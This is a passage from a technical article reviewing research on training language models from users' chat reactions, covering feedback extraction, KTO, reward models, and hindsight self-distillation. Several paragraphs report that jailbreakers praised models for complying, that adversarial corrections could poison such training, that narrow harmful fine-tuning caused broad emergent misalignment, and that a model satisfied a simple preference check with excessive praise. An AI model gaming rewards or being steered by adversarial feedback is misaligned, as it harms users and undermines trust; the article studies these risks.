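| repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| points out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| points out an error without a fix | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| asks for something the answer left out | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| praises the answer | "Thank you!" | 9 |

These 101 cases came from 77 conversations, or 35 per cent of the total, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues round to about 30 per cent. An earlier team had found only 11 reactions in 100 conversations with the self-feeding chatbot of 2019, although the chatbot made 48 errors in those conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that people react more to better models because they talk to them more naturally.

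Even the least informative complaints can help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also varied how much the comment revealed in their 2026 experiment with planted errors. Qwen3-8B repaired 49 per cent of the answers without a comment, 60 per cent when told only that something was wrong, 66 per cent when told what was wrong, and 81 per cent when told how to fix it.

### Extracting reactions from a million conversations

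To find reactions automatically, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the open model Mixtral-8x7B a whole conversation and a description of the five categories. The model had to copy out each reaction and name its category. A script then discarded any passage that did not appear in the user's messages.

Of the 134 passages Mixtral returned from the hand-labelled conversations, fewer than half (58) were real reactions. Those 58 were a little over half of the 101 reactions labelled by hand. Mixtral never labelled praise as a complaint. It needed the categories in its prompt. When prompted only for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, it returned 693 passages, and none matched the hand labels. It often picked the user's opening request, which can't be a reaction to anything.

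Of the million conversations, 334,319 were long enough to contain a reaction. Mixtral extracted 173,859 reactions from 115,312 of them, with about 15 complaints for every instance of praise. If its error rate was the same as on the test set, the human annotator would have judged more than half of these reactions not to be feedback.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues nevertheless trained models on the results. They first trained Mistral-7B to imitate 8,448 answers that users had praised, and then used KTO, the loss for single good-or-bad labels described earlier, to train on answers that users had called wrong as well. The table shows how often three automatic judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

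| Training data | Eurus | FsfairX | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random chats | 64 | 68 | 75 |
| Praised answers | 70 | 72 | 78 |
| Praised answers, then KTO with complaints | 74 | 75 | 79 |

Most of the gain came from training on chats of any kind. The original Mistral-7B had only learned to continue text, so almost any conversation would teach it to answer like an assistant. Selecting praised answers added 3 to 6 points, and using the complaints as well added another 1 to 4. Praise may help partly because it picks out answers by the stronger models in the collection.

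### A model that judges its own past moves

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in a much more controlled setting, a game. A person and a model see the same ten tangrams, abstract shapes made of simple pieces, in different orders. Only the person knows which three to five are the targets. The person describes the targets, the model selects or deselects shapes, and the person responds to what it did. They win if the model selects exactly the targets within 20 turns.

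The model was Idefics2-8B, which can process both images and text. Chen and colleagues first trained it on 25 games between people, after which it won 31 per cent of its games with paid workers. After each round of about 330 games, they used the original Idefics2-8B to label every move that a person had responded to. They gave it a text-only prompt to classify the person's latest message as positive or negative feedback. In the prompt, they explained that "no" and "undo" are usually negative, while "good", or moving on to the next step, is usually positive. A second version also allowed a neutral label.

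This works because a model can recognize "not that one" as negative feedback even if it can't identify which shape looks like a bat. When the labeller called a move positive, human annotators rated it neutral or positive more than 90 per cent of the time.

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of training on the labels. The first imitated the positive moves and ignored the rest. The second was KTO. The third was a simple form of reinforcement learning, with the update

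c · r · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here y is the move, and r is 1 for a positive label, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative. The factor c is 1 for positive moves and π(y | x) / p for negative ones, where p is the probability the model gave the move at the time it made the move. If training has already cut a bad move's probability from 0.4 to 0.04, c is 0.1, so the update shrinks instead of pushing the probability ever closer to zero.

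Imitating positive moves worked best. Ten shapes can form 1,024 selections, so ruling out one barely narrows down the correct choice. KTO did worst, and one KTO version began to produce invalid commands such as "Deselect select".

Over six rounds, the best version raised the share of games won from 31 to 82 per cent and cut the average game from 8.9 turns to 6.7. To check whether the workers had just become better at the game, Chen and colleagues brought back the original model in the last round, and it won 33 per cent of its games. The trained model's individual moves improved less, matching a human player's choice 53 per cent of the time, up from 31 per cent. The workers' corrections within each game accounted for much of the gap between moves matched and games won.

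This setting suits the method better than a general chatbot does. The person knows the right answer, sees each move immediately and has to correct mistakes to win. A new instruction usually means that the last move was fine, whereas a chatbot user may change the subject after giving up. The model also had to learn only one task, and Chen and colleagues think it probably got worse at others.

### When and why users react

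In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used the same five categories to label every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback became more common as conversations went on. In 34 randomly chosen WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second user messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards. The other 75 conversations, from LMSYS, can't be used to estimate how common feedback is, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in them.

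Other studies have counted much less feedback in WildChat. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as requests for revision. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used another model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages into positive, negative and neutral. The model labelled 17 per cent negative and 1 per cent positive.

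| Count of WildChat | What counted as feedback | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Any of the five categories | 88% of second messages |
| *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | Praise, or another attempt with feedback | 38% of follow-ups |
| Peng and colleagues | An explicit positive or negative reaction | 18% of follow-ups |
| Shi and colleagues | Any of 18 signs | 13% of conversations with several user messages |

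The differences are too large to come from sampling alone. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as feedback because it implies that the first plot was incomplete. A stricter reader would call it the next step in the task. Feedback rates are also high late in conversations partly because satisfied users leave early.

Liu and colleagues also found that refusals explain little of users' feedback. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of the model's answers, whether the user then complained, praised the answer or did neither. Praise was more troubling because it tended to follow slightly more toxic requests and, in LMSYS, worse-written ones. Many of those users were trying to get a model to break its safety rules, and they praised it when it complied.

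### Training on praise and blame alone

Training that rewards whatever users praise would therefore reward some harmful answers, and penalizing whatever they complain about would penalize answers for faults in the request. If a user asks for a poem and then complains that it should have been a sonnet, the first poem may have been fine. In LMSYS, requests that led to complaints scored 0.23 on a measure of prompt quality, compared with 0.31 for random requests, but WildChat showed no such gap.

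To test this kind of training, Liu and colleagues applied KTO to praised and criticized answers. They compared it with imitating new answers by GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, in three versions:

- answers to random requests,
- answers to requests that had led to a complaint, written without showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint,
- answers to the same requests, written with the complaint in view.

GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which come from real users and are about five times as long.

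| Logs | Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| LMSYS | KTO | 6.09 | 3.88 | 21.3 | −18.8 |
| LMSYS | New answers, random requests | 6.37 | 6.02 | 28.9 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS | New answers, complaint hidden | 6.53 | 5.87 | 28.7 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS | New answers, complaint shown | 6.68 | 5.86 | 24.5 | 41.5 |
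| WildChat | KTO | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| WildChat | New answers, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| WildChat | New answers, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| WildChat | New answers, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

KTO improved Mistral, the model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had used, but not Vicuna, which had already been trained to chat. Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed, and its WildBench score fell with both sets of logs. This suggests that part of the earlier success came from starting with a model that had much more room to improve. Detection errors also weaken the test. When GPT-4o-mini labelled whole conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

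### Training on what the complaint asked for

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint improved three of the four MT-Bench scores, by up to half a point on a ten-point scale. On WildBench, it lowered all four scores, including a 20-point drop for Mistral with the WildChat logs.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. Training on the complaint teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow clear instructions less closely. The design of their training examples supports this, because the model's input leaves out the complaint, as in the rewriting methods described earlier. If the user asked afterwards for a table, the model learns to add tables nobody requested. Guessing is more likely to help with short questions, which leave more unsaid.

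A comparison of the new answers supports the same conclusion. A reward model given only the original request rated the answer written with the complaint higher than the one written without it 19 per cent of the time for LMSYS and 9 per cent for WildChat. When the model was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 48 and 44 per cent.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper partly in reply to this result. They argue that automatic judges miss the corrections that users make possible. That could explain some of the reward model's preferences, but it explains the WildBench scores less convincingly, since the same GPT-4 judge gave higher marks on MT-Bench to models trained with the complaints. The judge may still miss more on harder questions. The 2026 experiments also only revised answers and did not train a model on them.

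Shi and colleagues used complaints more indirectly, by having GPT-4 summarize what each user seemed to prefer, such as short and direct answers, and write a new answer with that summary in its instructions. They paired the new answers with the rejected ones to make 20,281 preference pairs. Models trained on the pairs improved on standard tests and on a test that gave the judge a checklist of the user's preferences. When GPT-4 judged without the checklist, it often failed to favour the answers written to suit the user. Self-distillation, covered in the next section, uses the same kind of logs without a rewritten answer.

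### New requests and silence

The same follow-up question can count for or against an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat a question that continues the topic as a mild complaint if it asks for something the answer should have included. Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as a sign of engagement, which counts in the answer's favour. Both readings are plausible, but they push a model in opposite directions. Some messages also combine praise with a complaint and need to be split into parts, as a later section explains.

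*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) compared models' readings of user messages with users' own reports of dissatisfaction. In 107 English conversations with ChatGPT, users marked the answers that dissatisfied them, and 17.8 per cent of their follow-up messages came after such an answer. The paper tested how well GPT-5.1 could identify these messages from their text. The share of its flags that were correct, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds, was 25.9 per cent, compared with 17.8 for guessing. A small network trained for the task scored 33.1, but it scored 32.0 when given only ChatGPT's answer and not the user's reaction. The dataset is small, but the results suggest that users often show little sign of dissatisfaction in their next message.

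One user who had asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick was dissatisfied with the list but wrote only "5 more". Another user asked about programming a search function, then sent a line of code. When given the previous answer, GPT-5.1 wrongly classified this change of subject as dissatisfaction.

Most follow-ups contain no clear verdict on the answer. Peng and colleagues classified 82 per cent as neutral, and a manual check found that about 86 per cent of these were unrelated new requests. The user may have been satisfied, given up, or not read the answer closely. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read answers. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting the workers' preferences from 55 to 64 per cent. People who write no feedback may therefore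 still have preferences that a chat log doesn't record.

### A reward model trained on chat logs

Peng and colleagues dropped most of the neutral messages and trained a reward model on the remaining 186,000 examples. Their labels run from 1, for an outright rejection, through corrections and engaged follow-ups to 4, for explicit satisfaction. The model estimates the probability that the user's reaction y is above each level, and its score for an answer is

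R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which is the average reaction the model expects.

Unjustified complaints about refusals had an effect out of proportion to their number. Peng and colleagues used another model to find 572 cases in which a user had objected to a correct refusal, and they fixed those labels. With the corrections, the smaller of their two reward models preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4 per cent of the time, compared with only 28.5 per cent without them. However, the corrections also lowered its accuracy at preferring helpful answers when requests were harmless, from 97 to 72 per cent.

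The larger version scored 69.7 per cent on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model is fooled by style and length. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8. On the older RewardBench, the larger version did worse than seven of the eight. With the same amount of data, reward models were consistently better when the data came from ten times as many users.

Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B. At each step Llama generated eight answers to a request, and DPO trained it to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. Its average on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model scored the answers. When Llama generated all of its answers before training began, the average reached only 58.6.

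These results show that reactions reduced to a few grades can still improve a model that has already learned to chat, although KTO failed to improve Vicuna. One likely reason is that KTO trained Vicuna on logged answers, many from other models, while Llama learned from its own current answers. But Peng and colleagues also filtered their labels more carefully and started from a different model, so we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered most.

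## Training a model towards the answer it would give after reading the complaint

Hindsight self-distillation, described at the start of this article, lets a trainer use a complaint without first turning it into a grade or a rewritten answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues developed the method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), mainly for programming, where the feedback is an error message or a failed test. Kleine Buening and colleagues applied it to users' replies. Both groups call it Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

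### Rescoring the original answer

For each interaction triple (x, y, o), the model reads the same answer y twice. The first time, its prompt contains only the conversation x. The second time, the prompt also contains the reply o, with a note saying that this is a future user message and should guide the answer. The model writes nothing new in either pass. The trainer reads off the probability of each token and computes a score:

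A(yᵢ) = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

Suppose that after answering YES to "Is water wet?", the model has these probabilities for its next token:

| Next token | Without the objection | With "I said YES or NO only" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.25 | 0.90 | +1.28 |
| Comma | 0.30 | 0.02 | −2.71 |
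| Anything else | 0.45 | 0.08 | −1.73 |

The score for the comma is log(0.02 / 0.30), and the score for stopping is log(0.90 / 0.25). The probability of YES might rise from 0.80 to 0.81, which gives a score of 0.01, so training barely changes it.

Hübotter and colleagues show the same pattern in a real model. They asked Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it wrote a correct one. The feedback was "Don't include n." The strongly negative scores fell on the few tokens that set the end of the range, even though the feedback contained no code.

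The second prompt leaves out the original answer, so the model receives that answer only one token at a time while scoring it. "I said YES or NO only" makes sense without the answer, but "Make it shorter" is harder to use because the prompt doesn't show how long the answer was.

### Why the two descriptions agree

SDPO can be described as distillation, in which the model learns to match its own hindsight policy, or as reinforcement learning, in which the scores act as rewards for single tokens. The distillation loss is the one given at the start of this article:

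L = Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) ‖ π̄(· | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) )

At one position in the answer, write π(v) for the probability of token v without the reply and q(v) for its probability with the reply. The loss there is Σᵥ π(v) · log [π(v) / q(v)]. The trainer holds q fixed, so the gradient has two parts:

∇L = Σᵥ ∇π(v) · log [π(v) / q(v)] + Σᵥ π(v) · ∇log π(v)

The second part is zero. Each of its terms equals ∇π(v), and the probabilities always sum to one, so their changes cancel out. Replacing ∇π(v) with π(v) · ∇log π(v) in the first part, and writing A(v) for log [q(v) / π(v)], gives

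−∇L = Σᵥ π(v) · A(v) · ∇log π(v)

This is the standard update in reinforcement learning, which samples a token and makes it more or less likely in proportion to its score. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) points out that GRPO fits the same formula. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same score, based on the final reward, while SDPO scores each token separately.

If q were not held fixed, the model could reduce the loss by ignoring the reply, which would make both sets of probabilities the same. The loss doesn't account for how a different token would have changed the rest of the answer. Hübotter and colleagues tried adding a term for this and found no measurable benefit.

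### Scoring one token or many

The sum in the formula covers every possible next token, but a trainer can save computation by using only the token that the model wrote. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this gives the same update on average, and they use it in their experiments. But the two updates can differ a lot for a single answer.

A network computes a raw number for each token and converts these numbers into probabilities. The table shows how strongly each version of the update would push the raw numbers in the water example, with all the other tokens grouped as one.

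| Next token | Using all tokens | Using only the comma |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | +0.64 | +0.68 |
| Comma | −0.43 | −1.90 |
| Anything else | −0.21 | +1.22 |

If the update uses only the comma's score, it also makes all the other continuations after YES more likely, because that score contains no information about them. These errors cancel out over many answers if the model being trained wrote those answers. The proof assumes that it did, but the logged answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

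Scoring more tokens at each position worked better in both experiments that tested it. Hübotter and colleagues got better results by scoring the 100 most likely tokens than by scoring only the most likely one. Wang and colleagues used a related method in OpenClaw-RL, where three simulated users shared a model. The model needed 31.0 sessions on average to learn their preferences when the trainer scored only the tokens the model had written, and 10.3 when the trainer scored the four most likely tokens.

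### What the model must already be able to do

SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback in context, which improves with size. In the programming experiments, SDPO did worse than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about as well with slightly larger ones, and clearly better with Qwen3-8B. That model solved 27.9 per cent of 131 competition problems before training, 41.2 per cent after GRPO and 48.8 per cent after SDPO. Both methods trained the model on the test problems, with half of the test cases hidden, so these figures do not measure performance on new problems.

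Part of the gain came from the content of the feedback and part from scoring each token separately. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the scores into one number per answer, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less. Another method, which had the model write corrected programs and trained it to imitate the successful ones, reached 42.7 per cent and required twice as many generated answers.

Training on feedback can help even when the model can't write the correct answer after reading it. Hübotter and colleagues also picked problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, and trained it on one problem at a time. On 78 per cent of these problems, the model had no success after reading a single round of feedback. On the nine hardest problems, training with SDPO still found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 per cent of runs, compared with 41.5 per cent for trying again without training and 35.6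 per cent for keeping the feedback in the conversation. The model could apparently recognize some of its mistakes even when it couldn't yet avoid them.

Since the model is its own teacher, an error in one update can affect the next. When the teacher was always the current model, accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent and training eventually broke down. Accuracy reached 48.8 per cent with a teacher frozen at the start, and 49 to 51 per cent with one that changed slowly. Kleine Buening and colleagues also use the current model as the teacher, but their results show no such breakdown.

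### Training on real conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues started with the roughly 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback and removed about 6,000 in which the user never replied to an answer. The remaining 14,000 gave about 50,000 triples. They did not use a model to sort the replies into praise, complaints and new requests, although WildFeedback itself includes only chats that contain signs of feedback.

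They trained four models. The table shows each score before and after training. As before, IFEval tests instruction-following and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
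| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. Qwen3-4B had the largest single gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but got worse at mathematics and coding. The Olmo models hardly changed on most tests, and their gains on IFEval amount to one or two of its 541 prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores. On three further tests of knowledge and common sense, Qwen3-8B stayed the same.

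These gains are modest, but other methods had mixed results on similar logs, and KTO had failed to improve a model that could already chat. SDPO's gains cannot come from copying the logged answers, because training Qwen3-4B to imitate them had made it much worse.

To see how much the choice of conversations mattered, they trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 random conversations from WildChat. AlpacaEval rose to 50.7 and IFEval to 84.5, about half the gains from training on WildFeedback. Creative writing rose slightly to 14.0, mathematics and coding fell to 13.4, and MMLU-Pro barely changed at 62.4.

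The method seems to tolerate uninformative replies because they change the model's probabilities very little. Kleine Buening and colleagues plotted the scores for 24 example exchanges. In one, a user asked for an email to a teammate and then asked for a more formal tone, and words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative scores. When the user instead followed up with "What is 27*4?", the scores were close to zero throughout the email.

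Some unrelated replies produced small positive scores, mostly on tokens the model had been unsure about. Training on these scores makes the model more confident in what it already wrote, which might account for some of the change in benchmark scores. Swapping the replies between conversations would show how much of the improvement depends on what users said, but the experiments don't include this test.

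### Adapting to one user

SDPO can also train a model on one person's replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues had Qwen3-4B summarize Reddit posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. After 50 interactions, or about three updates of 16 interactions each, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time. This rose to more than 95 per cent after 200 interactions. The trained model did as well as, and sometimes better than, the original model did when its prompt included the user's preferences.

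When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones.

The simulated users were much easier to learn from than real people, because they were instructed to comment briefly on every answer and to mention only their preferences. The same model played both the user and the judge. The judge considered style but was told to ignore factual accuracy, so an update that made the summaries simpler but less accurate would have counted as a success.

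Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment with newer models in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*. In a similar test on general writing requests, judges preferred the models trained with self-distillation 84.5 to 89.0 per cent of the time. But the researchers object that nobody can tell from the changed weights which preferences the model has learned, or whether it will apply them in new situations.

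Their own method adds a written list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5. The model revises the list as it sees more conversations, and reads it during training and when answering. This raised two models' scores by 4.4 and 1.3 points and lowered a third's by 0.7. An operator can at least read and edit the list.

Hwang and colleagues also compared written notes with training on a task where the model had to learn a person's flight preferences from their past choices. The untrained models predicted the next choice correctly about 41 per cent of the time. Adding the list of guesses to the prompt, without training, raised this to 42 to 48 per cent. Self-distillation without the list raised it to 62 to 74 per cent. In this task, the models evidently learned trade-offs that they could not put into words well enough to use.

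### Whose reward the method maximises

SDPO has no explicit reward, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that under two assumptions it maximises the hidden reward of the user in the conversation.

The first assumption is that users tend to send the messages that serve them best:

p(o | x, y) = p(o | x) · exp( r(x, y, o) ) / Z(x, y)

Here r is the user's hidden reward when the reply o follows the answer y, p(o | x) is how common the reply is in general, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The second assumption is that the hindsight policy follows Bayes' rule, as in the reweighting by approval described earlier:

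π(y | x, o) = π(y | x) · p(o | x, y) / p(o | x)

Dividing by π(y | x) and taking logarithms gives the score of the whole answer:

log [ π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) ] = r(x, y, o) − log Z(x, y)

Averaging the right-hand side over the replies the user might send gives r(x, y) − log Z(x, y). An answer the user values more therefore gets a higher score, apart from the effect of the log Z(x, y) term.

Kleine Buening and colleagues call these assumptions idealised. The term Z(x, y) differs between answers, so the answer with the highest score may not have the highest reward. The second assumption also fits complaints badly. Suppose the model writes "YES, water is wet." 75 per cent of the time and a plain "YES" otherwise, and the user objects 90 per cent of the time to the first and 5 per cent of the time to the second. Given an objection, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the long answer from 75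 to 98 per cent, because the long answer is more likely to have caused the objection.

A model that followed Bayes' rule in this way would behave like the feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues, which produces the kind of answer that tends to get a given comment. SDPO works because the prompt tells the model to use the message as guidance, and the model then corrects its answer. The experiments are better evidence for the method than this derivation is.

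The derivation still shows that SDPO learns what a good answer is only from the user and from the model's own reading of the user's message. If the user wants misleading answers or help that breaks the operator's rules, their reply can make such answers more likely, just as a fair correction can make good answers more likely. For this reason, Kleine Buening and colleagues say that SDPO cannot by itself distinguish benign from adversarial signals. They suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt that tell the model how to interpret feedback, but they did not test this. A later section covers deliberate attacks.

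### Separating the verdict from the advice

In OpenClaw-RL, Wang and colleagues first have a judge read the answer and the user's reply and extract two signals from them. The model that then rescores the answer doesn't see the raw reply. The judge can be a copy of that model.

The evaluative signal is a vote of +1, −1 or 0. A request to redo or change something counts as −1, and an unrelated follow-up counts as 0. The directive signal is a hint of one to three sentences. The judge writes it only if the user's reply shows how the answer could have been better. Because the judge has read the answer, it can turn a reply like "make it shorter" into advice that makes sense without the answer.

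A bad hint can make the hindsight policy favour tokens that the model would almost never write, and training towards these tokens is unstable. So the judge writes three hints. For each one, the trainer counts, at every position in the answer, how many of the model's four most likely next tokens are still in the top four after the model has read the hint. It keeps the hint with the highest total.

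The trainer then computes a score for each of those four tokens:

A(v) = w(v) · clip( log π(v | x, h) − log π(v | x), −C, C )

Here h is the hint, and w(v) gives more weight to tokens that the model was likely to write. The clip limits the difference to between −C and C. With C at 1, as in the experiments with simulated users, the values of −2.71 and +1.28 in the water example would become −1 and +1. The full loss adds the two signals with equal weight:

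L = L(votes) + L(hints)

The vote gives a single score for the whole answer. If the judge finds no hint, the second part is zero and the model learns from the vote alone.

Hübotter and colleagues had also tried combining SDPO with a reward, which helped their smallest model and slightly hurt the larger ones. The combination probably helps more in conversation because few user replies contain usable advice, whereas programming exercises provide detailed feedback after most failures.

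The choice of hint had a large effect. With a 32-billion-weight model, learning took 12.5 sessions on average when the trainer chose hints by overlap and 16.1 when it chose them at random. Learning from votes alone took 15.8, so randomly chosen hints did not help. The larger model learned no faster than the 4-billion-weight one, which needed 10.3 sessions.

*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) supports condensing feedback first. In one example, an agent looks up a customer using details it made up, and the system replies only that it found no such user. A summary of what happened later in the task moved the scores to the point where the agent had gone wrong. On three benchmarks, this method matched or beat GRPO with an eighth as many trial runs.

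### Training compared with stored notes

Wang and colleagues compared OpenClaw-RL with two memory systems, Mem0 and Cognee. The averages at the start of this article don't show the differences between the three simulated users. The table shows how many sessions each user needed before the assistant's first reply was satisfactory three times in a row.

| User and preference | Shared model: training | Shared model: Mem0 / Cognee | Own model: training | Own model: Mem0 / Cognee |
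|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student: no bold text, lists or other signs of AI | 11.6 | 13.6 / 14.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 / 15.6 |
| Teaching assistant: grading comments of at least 100 tokens | 8.2 | 15.8 / 15.4 | 11.8 | 16.0 / 14.8 |
| Teacher: warm, encouraging comments | 11.4 | 14.2 / 14.8 | 14.0 | 15.8 / 15.0 |

When each user had a separate model, notes worked better for the student, and training worked better for the other two. Sharing a model made training faster for everyone but made little difference to the memory systems. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three preferences are related, so that learning one helps with the others. A simpler explanation is that a shared model receives about three times as much training data for each session a user has. Unlike these three users, real customers may want incompatible things.

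The preferences were easy to check automatically, and the model sometimes satisfied them crudely. Before training, it commented on one pupil's solution with only "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, it wrote several sentences of praise with five emojis, calling a routine conversion from days to hours "Brilliant work!" The simulated teacher had asked for encouragement, but a real teacher might find this excessive.

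Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison a model that learns this way. A model trained on one person's conversations may also store private information in its weights.

### Why step-by-step criticism can teach more than a model solution

*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) found that after a failed attempt, a critique that followed the model's own steps worked better than a complete, correct solution, even though the solution might seem more informative.

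One experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems with three kinds of feedback. The first version was trained with GRPO on whether its final answer was right. In the second, the hindsight policy was given a reference solution. In the third, it was given a critique from a 32-billion-parameter model that had access to the reference solution and the attempt. This critic copied the correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step, and continued from there in the style of the attempt. Each trained model attempted each of 30 new problems 12 times.

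| Feedback | Correct attempts (%) | Problems where the most common answer was correct (%) | Problems solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (GRPO) | 19.7 | 26.7 | 76.7 |
| Reference solution | 30.6 | 43.3 | 86.7 |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.8 | 56.7 | 90.0 |

The reference solution did worse because its words, notation and steps differed from those in the model's attempt. Even when the attempt was entirely correct, the hindsight policy gave most of its tokens negative scores, so the update mixed corrections with differences in style. With the critique, correct steps got positive scores, and the clearly negative scores clustered just after the first mistake.

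The scores depended on what the critic copied. When it quoted the faulty step before correcting it, the quotation made the model more likely to repeat the fault, and most scores were positive. When it confirmed that a step was correct without repeating it, the correct tokens got negative scores. Kara and Ersoy suggest that the cause is induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated passage the way it went before. Hübotter and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they put the original attempt in the hindsight prompt, which pulled the model back towards that attempt and lowered accuracy from 48.3 to 44.5 per cent.

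If users' messages have the same effect, training on "the first part is right, but the ending is wrong" could make the model less likely to produce the correct first part too. Few users would copy out the correct part of an answer to prevent this.

The evidence comes from one small model and one dataset. Each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points in the last two columns, so the critique leads the reference solution by four problems in the second-to-last column and one in the last. Kara and Ersoy also chose difficult problems, on which they expected self-distillation to do well against GRPO, and reported each method's best test result from any point in training.

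The critic can also be wrong. In one published example, the task is to find how many solutions the equation 2x + 3y = 763 has. The model looked for integer solutions and answered that there are infinitely many, which is true if x and y can be negative. The reference solution counted only non-negative integers and gave 127. The critic followed it and marked the model's step as an error. Self-distillation would then train the model to assume that x and y can't be negative, even though that condition isn't in the question.

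## Deciding how widely a correction should apply

A user who writes "no emojis when I write to my boss" has stated a rule and when it applies. Training on this complaint tends to make the model drop emojis from other messages too, because the training examples include only conversations where the rule applied, and no messages to friends, where the emojis should stay.

A thumbs-down on the same email doesn't show what the user disliked or whether the objection applies to other emails. An operator might work out where it applies by comparing many ratings of emails sent to bosses and to friends, but the written rule already specifies this.

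### Why training spreads a correction

The model uses the same weights for every answer, so an update that makes emojis less likely in one email can make them less likely everywhere. Training also seems to favour broad changes. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models fine-tuned on harmful answers in one area then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The models could learn the narrow behaviour alone, but the general version was more stable and more efficient. In a research update on the same work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the researchers had to add a KL penalty on changes in other areas to get models that gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally.

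How widely a behaviour spreads also depends on the setting in which the model learns it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models, each on one of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, and under one of 15 system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message). Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while behaviour learned under some of the other prompts stayed confined to those prompts. The further a prompt moved the model's internal state from its default, the less the behaviour spread, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 for the two base models. Most chats take place in or near the default setting, so corrections from them should spread easily.

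The goblins come from a real case. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors with creatures while training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The news site The Decoder reports in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* that this personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. The other third of the mentions appeared in modes where nobody had meant to encourage them.

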